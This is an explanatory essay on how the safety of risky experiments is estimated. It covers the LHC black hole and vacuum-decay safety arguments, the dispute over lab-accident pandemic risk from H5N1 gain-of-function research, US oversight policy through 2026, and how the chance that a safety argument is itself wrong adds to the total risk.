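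The flaw is that if a bubble had reached the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. Observers always find that their own planet has survived, whether such catastrophes are common or rare, so its survival alone does not show that they are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made this point in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005).

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that bubbles strike any given place once every 100 million years on average. The chance that a place lasts an extra billion years is then e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so almost all observers would live on planets that formed very early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

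This bound can replace the naive one in the RHIC calculation. Spread evenly over 14 billion years, 10⁴⁷ collisions come to about 7 × 10³⁶ a year. If these cause at most one catastrophe in a billion years, the chance per collision is at most

10⁻⁹ / (7 × 10³⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁶

and the chance for all of RHIC's collisions is at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. Allowing for the survivors' bias therefore weakens the bound by a factor of about 14, which hardly matters at this scale. The objection is more serious when the number of natural trials is small.

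The bias is easier to avoid when a catastrophe would destroy only a single planet or star. Astronomers can look at other planets and stars, since people on Earth would have survived the loss of one and could have noticed it.

### Black holes that might not evaporate

The 1999 reviewers spent little time on black holes. They estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force, and they called an accelerator able to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream". Their calculation assumed that space has three dimensions.

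Two years later, Johnson recounts, Steven Giddings and another physicist pointed out that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions too small to see. With *D* dimensions of space and time in all, gravity at very short range would weaken with distance as

1 / *r*^(*D* − 2)

which is the familiar inverse square when *D* is 4. A larger *D* means that gravity strengthens much faster as two particles approach each other. The extra dimensions were speculative and still are. But the 1999 argument had failed as a guide to future colliders, and the cause was a premise that hardly anyone had thought of as a premise.

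CERN's 2003 safety report accepted that the LHC would make black holes if these theories were right, but its case for safety relied on the black holes evaporating. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes radiate energy, and that smaller ones radiate it faster. One made at the LHC should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

But no one had observed this radiation. In 2003 Adam Helfer, a mathematician, argued that the prediction relied on "dubious assumptions". William Unruh, whose own work had helped establish the prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold in 2004 that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later told the *New York Times* that critics of the LHC had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

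Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, agreed that part of Hawking's original derivation of black hole evaporation was unsound, but noted that several other derivations reach the same result without the faulty step. There is also a more general reason to expect decay. If two quarks can combine to make a black hole, quantum mechanics allows the black hole to turn back into ordinary particles unless some conserved quantity prevents it, and no such quantity is known. The argument for evaporation was strong, but CERN's case that black holes posed no danger depended on it alone. Giddings and Mangano examined what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

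### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

The obvious second argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth since it formed. A cosmic-ray proton of energy *E* that strikes a proton at rest makes available a collision energy of

√(2 *E* *m*)

where *m* is the proton's mass expressed as energy. Matching the LHC's 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV) takes a cosmic ray of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. The most energetic ones on record have around a thousand times as much.

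Ellis and colleagues, who made up CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group, compared the LHC's collisions with those that cosmic rays have already caused. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over the collider's planned life. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of sufficient energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of a billion programmes on the Sun and about 10³¹ across the visible universe, with about 3 × 10¹³ more every second. The count is lower if the rays are heavy nuclei, because their energy is split among many protons and neutrons. Giddings and Mangano's rougher estimate is that rays made entirely of iron would still have produced more than a thousand times as many collisions on Earth as the LHC would.

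These figures do not prove that colliders are safe, because black holes made by cosmic rays would move much faster than those made in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it makes keeps moving at almost the speed of light. An uncharged black hole smaller than a proton would hit almost nothing on its way through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano estimate that it would have to pass through roughly three million kilometres of rock to slow down, and the Earth is less than 13,000 kilometres across. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel. Most black holes made this way would still exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second, but a few might be slow enough to stay, and the Earth's survival of the fast ones would not show that it could survive these.

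Electric charge would solve the problem, because charged objects slow down in matter in a well-understood way and most black holes made from quarks would start out charged. The Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both are still here, so stable charged black holes are either harmless or do not exist. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although the two processes depend on very similar physics. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they assumed it did and calculated how fast such a black hole would grow.

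### How long the Earth would have

A black hole inside the Earth gains mass at a rate

d*M*/d*t* = π *r*² ρ *v*

where *r* is the distance within which it can capture matter, ρ is the density of the matter and *v* is the speed of the black hole. At first it can take a nucleus only if its gravity overcomes the electrical forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows in like a liquid, at a rate that depends on the speed of sound.

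How fast the black hole grows depends mainly on how far the stronger, extra-dimensional gravity extends. If ordinary gravity takes over at a distance smaller than an atom, growth almost stops, and after 100 billion years the black hole would weigh less than a million tonnes. If the stronger gravity extends further, growth can be fast enough to matter.

Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and the slowest plausible rate inside dense stars, so that errors in both calculations would overstate the danger. The table shows their results.

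| Dimensions of space and time | Shortest time to endanger the Earth | Longest time for a dense star to survive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (worst case) | About 300,000 years | A few thousand years | White dwarfs |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | A few thousand years | White dwarfs |
| 7 | 6 billion to more than 80 billion years | Under 80 million years once a black hole is trapped | White dwarfs |
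| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years once a black hole is trapped | Neutron stars |

Only the first two rows are alarming, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable or swallow it within several billion years anyway. The evidence from white dwarfs is strongest for those two rows.

The two halves of the argument also overlap. If the stronger gravity extends less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across), black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth for billions of years. If it extends more than about 15 ångströms, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. Both arguments apply between 15 and 200 ångströms. This overlap protects better than a precise calculation with no margin, because either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without leaving a gap.

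### White dwarfs, neutron stars and magnetic fields

A white dwarf is the remains of a star, with about the Sun's mass packed into a ball the size of the Earth. A fast black hole crossing one passes through far more matter than it would in an ordinary star. In six dimensions, the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would stop after passing through about half the matter along the diameter of a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun. In seven dimensions, stopping it would take a somewhat heavier white dwarf. Once stopped, it would consume the star about 19,000 times as fast as it would consume the Earth.

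Magnetic fields complicate this, because a charged cosmic ray loses energy in a strong field and may reach the surface with too little to reproduce an LHC collision. In a field of a million gauss, a proton arriving head-on at a white dwarf's equator has at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, and this limit falls with the square of the field. Giddings and Mangano therefore needed white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss, masses roughly equal to the Sun's or greater, and ages of at least 100 million years. They listed eight such stars. These stars should have trapped thousands of black holes within ten million years, even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus.

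The argument depends on astronomers having correctly measured the mass, age and magnetic field of eight faint stars, one of which had a disputed mass. It also assumes that these stars receive about as many cosmic rays as the Earth does. Neither assumption seems likely to be wrong for all eight stars.

If there are eight or more dimensions, even heavy white dwarfs may not stop the largest black holes, so Giddings and Mangano turned to neutron stars, which are denser and would stop one within a fraction of a millimetre. But neutron stars have magnetic fields of at least 10⁸ gauss, enough to drain most cosmic rays of their energy. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hit the companion and make black holes there, which are uncharged and so pass through the neutron star's field unaffected and hit the star. If a tenth of the rays are protons,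 a typical pair should have produced about ten of the heaviest black holes, though one would be enough. Neutrinos from space, which also have no charge, should produce many more, but no experiment had yet measured neutrinos of the required energy.

Giddings and Mangano expected better data on cosmic rays to strengthen the neutron-star argument. Measurements at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina have since weakened it, because they suggest that cosmic rays contain a larger share of heavy nuclei at the highest energies. This affects the safety case only slightly. In eight or more dimensions, black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, and the white-dwarf calculation already allowed for cosmic rays made entirely of iron.

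Plaga's objection that very small black holes might slip through white dwarfs concerns another assumption, the minimum mass of a black hole. Giddings and Mangano set it at three times the energy scale at which gravity becomes strong. Plaga accepted this minimum for ordinary research but not for a safety argument, because no theory reliably describes lighter black holes. Plaga's second argument used a different model, in which a black hole might release the energy of 12 megatons of TNT every second. Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered the second argument within 19 days but did not address the first. The two physicists who had devised the model later co-wrote a paper arguing that it implied no danger at the LHC. By late 2009, the point about very small black holes was the only part of the technical dispute without a direct answer.

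### Who did the reviewing

Johnson, a law professor, worried less about the physics than about the people producing it. CERN described its 2003 panel as independent, though one of the six members worked there. It made no such claim for the 2008 group, whose five members all came from its own theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written a paper the group relied on. His co-author, Giddings, had already secured a visiting post at CERN for 2009. The two gave the paper to CERN's reviewers before showing it to other physicists.

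Mangano told an Oxford conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". A physicist at CERN who believes this has a strong motive to conclude that the collider is safe, but may also have good reasons for that conclusion.

Johnson also complains that the rationale kept changing while the conclusion did not. The argument in 1999 was that no collider could make a black hole. In 2003 it was that black holes would evaporate, and by 2008 it was that evidence from white dwarfs showed they were harmless even if they did not evaporate. CERN commissioned the reviews when the press asked questions or a start date approached. This pattern should worry anyone who reads a safety case, because it could mean that the authors had fixed the conclusion first, though it could also mean that they were repairing a sound case.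 Readers can tell which by checking whether the new argument still needs the old premise, and the white-dwarf argument does not need black holes to evaporate.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Johnson says that the 2008 group had retreated almost entirely from the evaporation argument, but Ellis and colleagues still present it as the first reason for thinking the LHC safe. Johnson also faults CERN's Scientific Policy Committee for citing the survival of the Sun, saying that Giddings and Mangano never used that argument, but they did use it for charged black holes. Johnson has a stronger objection to how Ellis and colleagues present the 100,000 natural LHC programmes. They remark that "the planet still exists", but explain only several pages later why this argument fails for fast, uncharged black holes.

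Opponents went to court in several countries, but no court ruled on the physics. According to Johnson, a Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaties, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter to *Scientific American*, and a co-plaintiff sued the US government to require an environmental review. The judge took the case seriously but found that American funding for the LHC did not give the court jurisdiction. A German complaint reached the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected it in 2010.

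CERN answered its critics mostly by pointing to other physicists. Its Scientific Policy Committee assigned the 2008 work to five reviewers, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and they endorsed it, as did a division of the American Physical Society and Britain's Institute of Physics. When Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that a black hole might consume the Earth in little more than five years, CERN asked a director at a Max Planck institute in Germany to respond, and he found the argument invalid. These endorsements carry some weight, but they came from the same profession, and none was the judgement Johnson wanted, from someone with nothing to lose if the machine stayed off.

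### What running the collider has added

John Ellis told CERN staff in August 2008 that the best answer was to get the LHC working, and that "within a few weeks time" everyone would know the reviewers had been right. Johnson rightly objects that a slow-growing black hole could sit in the Earth unnoticed for a very long time. The LHC has been colliding protons since late 2009, at 13 TeV or more since 2015. This record is some evidence against Rössler's five-year figure, although only survivors could observe it, but almost none against a black hole that takes 50,000 years to grow.

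The experiments have added further evidence. Collisions that lose energy into extra dimensions would leave a detectable imbalance. In 2021 the team running ATLAS, one of the LHC's two main detectors, reported finding none. In the standard models with two to six extra dimensions, this result means that gravity could become strong only at energies of at least about 6 TeV. If a black hole must weigh three times that, as Giddings and Mangano assumed, the lightest would need about 18 TeV. That is more than the LHC can supply, so in those models it probably cannot make one. This argument doesn't cover models with strongly curved extra dimensions, and Plaga's doubt about the factor of three still applies. The lead-ion collisions have also matched the furnace model, under which strangelets are very unlikely to form.

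This evidence came only after the LHC had run. Plaga had suggested raising the energy in small steps so that the results of each step could inform the next. Something similar happened by accident when an electrical fault damaged the LHC in 2008 and CERN restarted it at half its design energy.

Some of this work will have to be repeated for the next collider. In March 2025 CERN published a feasibility study for a ring 91 kilometres around. The existing arguments cover its first stage, which would collide electrons and positrons at energies far below the LHC's. A later stage, planned for the 2070s, would collide protons at about 85 TeV. Natural collisions at that energy are more than a thousand times rarer than at 14 TeV, but there are still more than enough to rule out vacuum decay.

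The white-dwarf argument does not carry over so easily. In six dimensions, if the strength of gravity is set as pessimistically as Giddings and Mangano set it, the formula they used makes the matter needed to stop a black hole rise as the 10/3 power of its mass. Stopping a 40 TeV black hole would take about 33 times as much matter as stopping a 14 TeV one, more than five times what even their heaviest model white dwarf contains. By the same formulas, the 40 TeV black hole could still endanger the Earth within about ten million years. Neutron stars might fill this gap in the argument, or the safety case might have to rely on evaporation again, but citing the 2008 paper would not be enough to show that a machine six times as powerful is safe.

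## Multiplying the steps to an accident: the gain-of-function dispute

Cosmic rays have already caused far more collisions than the LHC ever will, but there is no comparable natural record for laboratory leaks. For such accidents, assessors usually break the pathway into steps, estimate the probability of each from whatever records exist, and multiply the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have long worked this way, and some AI developers now do something similar in their risk reports.

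For a pathway with three steps, A, B and C, the calculation is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright bar means "given". The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails one time in 100. Multiplying gives one in 10,000 for both failing. But if both draw power from a supply that fails one time in 500, the true figure is at least one in 500.

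The product also covers only the pathway described, so any omitted pathway counts as having zero probability. Because no probability exceeds one, adding steps can only lower the result, so an activity looks safer when its pathway is described in more detail. All of these problems arose in a dispute about influenza research, where two published estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of about 40 million.

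### The bird flu experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The disputed kind makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn which natural strains deserve the most attention. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta about a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but did not spread reliably from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result. As *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts, the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended against publishing the two papers. Both came out in 2012 after further review.

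In January 2012 the two teams' lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three of the leading researchers then called for work to resume because the conditions for it "have been met in some countries", and the group declared the pause over. The scientists had no agreed estimate of the risk when they started the pause or when they ended it.

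Critics of gain-of-function experiments wanted an estimate of the risk. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics drawn up after the Second World War. They read the Code as requiring that an experiment that endangers life have a humanitarian benefit that is large enough to offset the risk and unobtainable by safer means. Applying the first condition requires some idea of how large the risk is.

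### From an infected worker to a pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, began their worked example with infections among laboratory staff. American laboratories that handle select agents, the most tightly regulated pathogens, reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four containment levels, between 2004 and 2010. These occurred over about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for a year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In a second record, the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

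The next step is the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak that nobody can control. A computer simulation had put this at 10 to 20%, and simpler models ranged from about 5% to 60%. Using the wider range, the chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year runs from

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

to

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

which Lipsitch and Inglesby round to between 0.01% and 0.1%. The NIAID figures give 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

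To estimate the harm, they noted that past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38% of the world's population. They assumed a death rate of 1% for a greatly weakened virus and 60% for one as deadly as the recorded H5N1 cases. With seven billion people, this gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives the lower figure as 2 million, apparently by mistake, since its expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year requires about 20 million. The upper expected toll is 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

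Even the lower probability, one in 10,000, is a hundred times the highest that Koessler and colleagues found to be acceptable in other industries for an accident killing 1,000 people. If the estimate is roughly right, no ordinary standard would permit the work unless its benefits were enormous.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons its result might be too high or too low. It could overstate the risk because most of this work takes place in laboratories with more than the usual level 3 precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could understate the risk because the four infections all happened at level 3, while the 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4. Other countries may also have lower standards than the United States.

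### Fouchier's reply

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier accepted the method but rejected the inputs, because national accident records cover all sorts of laboratories and pathogens, whereas each laboratory has its own safeguards. At Erasmus, staff handle the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets and work in pairs when handling animals. The centre vaccinates them against the strain they study, gives them antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure, and quarantines anyone who may have caught the virus.

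Fouchier quantified these differences. The table breaks down the gap between the two estimates for a facility like the one at Erasmus, where ten people have access.

| Adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses | 4 | None of the reported infections involved a virus, so "fewer than one" replaces four |
| Counting by worker instead of by laboratory | 3.4 | Ten workers, against an average of 34 per laboratory in the records |
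| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | About 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | About 80% effectiveness |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with references to earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | One contact or none, instead of about 100 in five days |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

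With the first five adjustments, Fouchier expected less than one laboratory infection in a million years. With all eight, he expected an infection that spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years. He called this "negligible", given that the Earth is about five billion years old.

These eight adjustments account for the entire 40-million-fold gap. The three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000, and none of them comes from measuring how well the precaution works in a laboratory. Fouchier admitted that nobody had exact figures for the individual safety measures and described the chosen values as conservative. Without those three adjustments, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of about 400, which is large but much easier to argue about.

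### Precautions that fail together

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed nearly every row. Even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 0.15% per laboratory-year by the 3/*n* rule for no observed events, barely below the 0.2% they had started from. Many of those laboratories also worked with bacteria, so the record for viruses is shorter than 2,044 laboratory-years and the upper bound should be higher.

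They also found double counting. Many workers in the accident records had received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% is already largely the rate of infections that occurred despite those protections, and the calculation divides by them again. They thought clinical data supported a factor of five to eight for reduced shedding if doctors treated the infection in time, and a factor of one if nobody noticed it.

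The question of noticing affects more than one row. Drugs after exposure, reduced shedding and quarantine all depend largely on somebody realising that an exposure has happened. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Quarantine and treatment might each cut the chance of spread a hundredfold in the other nine cases, but they do almost nothing in the tenth. Together they divide the overall risk by about

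1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 10

where Fouchier's multiplication gives 10,000. One in ten may even be optimistic. A review of laboratory infections that both sides cite found that in most cases nobody could identify a direct cause, which suggests that many failures went unnoticed at the time.

A rough compromise shows how much depends on this one input. The calculation divides the 0.15% bound by Fouchier's full factor of ten for better equipment and training, with no further reduction for preventing infection. The other assumptions are that one infection in ten escapes notice and that, for the rest, treatment divides the chance of spread by eight and quarantine divides it by a further hundred. The resulting chance of a pandemic is between about one in 1.4 million and one in 110,000 per laboratory-year. That is more than a hundred times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 300,000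 times higher than Fouchier's.

This compromise still leaves out the risk that staff will mistake dangerous material for safe material and send it out of a high-containment laboratory. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three such accidents, involving anthrax, Ebola and H5N1. Each time, staff wrongly believed that the material was harmless or did not contain the dangerous strain. Workers who received it had no reason to take special precautions, and the first laboratory's sealed cabinets, vaccines and quarantine rules could not protect them. If such a mix-up infected someone once in a million years, with a 5% chance of uncontrolled spread, it would add a risk of one in 20 million per year, more than a thousand times Fouchier's total. When an estimate is this low, the omitted pathways are likely to contribute more risk than those it includes.

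Fouchier doubted whether the virus would spread between people, but if ferret results are a poor guide to people, the experiments are less useful as well as less dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that researchers had justified the experiments as a way of learning which natural viruses might start a human pandemic. If only a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people and nobody knew which, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who relied on the results would be responding to the wrong strains three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that animal models can teach general biology without predicting human outcomes, as mice do in immunology. That defends the research as basic science but weakens the claim that it gives early warning of a pandemic.

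Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that Erasmus's extra precautions deserved some credit and left impartial assessors to decide how much. They also cited Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on argument failure, because an estimate as low as one in 33 billion years could easily be wrong.

Each side had something at stake. Fouchier did the research and declared funding from the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly opposed the ferret experiments before anyone commissioned an independent assessment. Lipsitch and Inglesby have the stronger arguments. The general records fit Erasmus poorly, but that does not justify a number as small as Fouchier's.

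### The accident record

Past accidents provide fairly good evidence about the first step but very little about the later ones. Pathogens from high-containment laboratories have infected people in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. In Beijing in 2004, the SARS virus infected laboratory workers and spread to others before anyone recognised the outbreak. Nine people fell ill and one died. Public health workers then stopped the outbreak, which supports Fouchier's view that outbreaks from laboratories usually spread no further. Influenza would be harder to stop. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, nobody has ever controlled a readily transmissible strain once it had become widespread.

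The closest thing to a precedent is the 1977 influenza epidemic, caused by a virus very similar to strains from the 1950s. Lipsitch and Galvani are among those who have attributed it to a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, that laboratories then had little containment, and that researchers were also testing live strains on people. Whether the cause was an accident or one of those tests, research would have started a global outbreak. But if Fouchier is right about containment, the epidemic is weak evidence of how often modern laboratories fail.

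Fouchier's evidence was a decade of influenza transmission studies without a recorded infection. That record is too short to distinguish between the two estimates. Even if the infection rate were 0.2% per laboratory-year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 82% chance of recording no infections. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the same work would carry a 1 to 10% chance of a pandemic, so the absence of a pandemic also proves little.

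The records also give very different infection rates. The select-agent data imply one level 3 infection per 17,500 workers per year, and the NIAID data imply one per 106, about 165 times as many. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a worker. The first figure includes everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they go in, while the second counts hours of actual work. An assessor who wants a low estimate can use the first figure without making an arithmetical error.

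The true accident rate is higher than the reported rate by an unknown amount, because some accidents go unreported. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that underreporting is the rule internationally, and that an earlier review had singled out the Netherlands, where Fouchier works, for inadequate surveillance. The data may improve, because in August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed that the institutions it funds report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection, and every incident at the two highest containment levels. The current rules apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft would also cover work with natural pathogens that cause human disease.

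Fouchier argued that the next influenza pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% per year. Fouchier's claim is true on the compromise figures above, but at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, about thirty laboratories doing this work would match the natural rate. In any case, Kent's objection to the asteroid test applies here too.

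### The Gryphon assessment

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to carry out the independent assessment. The advisory board helped design the study by issuing a framework in May 2015, and NIH separately commissioned an ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016). Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarised the results for the board after eight months of work on influenza viruses and coronaviruses. The study had three parts: a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of theft and misuse, and an assessment of benefits.

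Gryphon mainly estimated relative risk, which meant asking how much more dangerous an accident with an altered virus would be than the same accident with a natural one. The appeal of this approach is that uncertain inputs can cancel. Write the risk as the rate of laboratory infections, *i*, times the chance of uncontrolled spread, *s*, times the number of deaths, *d*. The ratio between an altered and a natural virus is

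(*i* × *s*₁ × *d*₁) / (*i* × *s*₀ × *d*₀) = (*s*₁ × *d*₁) / (*s*₀ × *d*₀)

and the infection rate, which Fouchier and his critics disputed so fiercely, drops out. Gryphon needed this because it lacked good data on human error in biological laboratories, such as how often people mislabel a sample or skip a step. Without such data, any absolute estimate of how often accidents cause infections depends heavily on guesswork or on error rates borrowed from other industries.

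A relative figure cannot show whether a risk is acceptable, so Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms. A relative figure also depends on which virus is used as the baseline. In February 2016 Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic strain, and almost any altered virus seems less dangerous when compared with that strain than with seasonal influenza.

Klotz (2015), one of the critics, had less than a month to respond to Gryphon's report of about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* examines only the chapter on accidents and relies largely on Gryphon's own numbers. Gryphon's assessment was more independent than either side's calculation, but it did not resolve their disagreement about absolute risk. Better data on human error would have done more to settle that than another model.

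### How the US government decided

In October 2014, after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and H5N1 became public, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate two months later, so it cannot have prompted the pause. Opponents of the pause feared it would harm laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that it affected only 18 of the more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses.

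The pause ended in December 2017. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the advisory board had recommended lifting it once the government had a system for reviewing such experiments, and the health department followed that advice. The new framework applied to pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", and its definition uses "likely" four times without giving a probability. The Gryphon study informed the board's advice, but officials then judged experiments case by case, and outsiders could not easily check their reasoning. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the experiments went ahead.

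The COVID-19 pandemic revived the question because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. A new policy in May 2024 widened the range of experiments requiring special review, although it was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Both camps liked parts of the policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave it an A minus, marking it down for secrecy. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who had warned against impeding useful research, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

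A year later, before there was much chance to see whether the policy worked, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for stricter rules. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for those rules had passed without a new policy. NIH meanwhile suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so the step from one infected worker to an uncontrolled pandemic is very unlikely. Even a crude calculation of the probability of each step would have separated those projects from work on contagious influenza.

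The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for the most dangerous work, which was previously reviewed case by case. The ban covers research that seeks, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A single independent review body must examine borderline proposals and recommend whether to fund them. Work done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

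These rules do not require anyone to estimate the chance of a pandemic. Borderline research needs review if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This sensibly keeps reviewers from chasing every conceivable result, but it sets a minimum probability without giving a number, and that minimum does not fall as the possible harm grows. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a 1% chance of creating a pandemic virus counts as "highly unlikely", and a 1% chance would still matter on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures for the later steps.

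The government argues that some research carries risks its benefits cannot justify, and that funding agencies should not be the only judges of their own projects. The American Society for Microbiology answers that the categories are too broad and will hamper the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gronvall objects that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The policy partly allows for this by requiring researchers to stop and notify their funder within 24 hours if a project may have entered one of its categories. But those who fail to recognise that it has can lose federal funding for up to five years.

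The rules set deadlines of October 2026 for the review body and mid-November for the agencies' guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Lipsitch, who spent more than a decade asking for tighter control, told *Science* that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in remarks reprinted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

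## Adding the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years, like every tiny probability in a safety case, came from an argument that could contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg include the chance of a mistake in the estimate itself. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound, which gives

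P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A decision-maker needs P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, but a safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Calculating P(X) also requires P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, P(not A), the probability that it is not, and P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is not. P(X | not A) is usually the hardest to estimate, because it applies when the best available analysis is wrong.

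Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at no more than one in a billion. A reviewer thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and that if it fails, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. Taking the bound at its highest, the total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Argument failure accounts for 99% of it. If the developer refined the analysis until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 1%.

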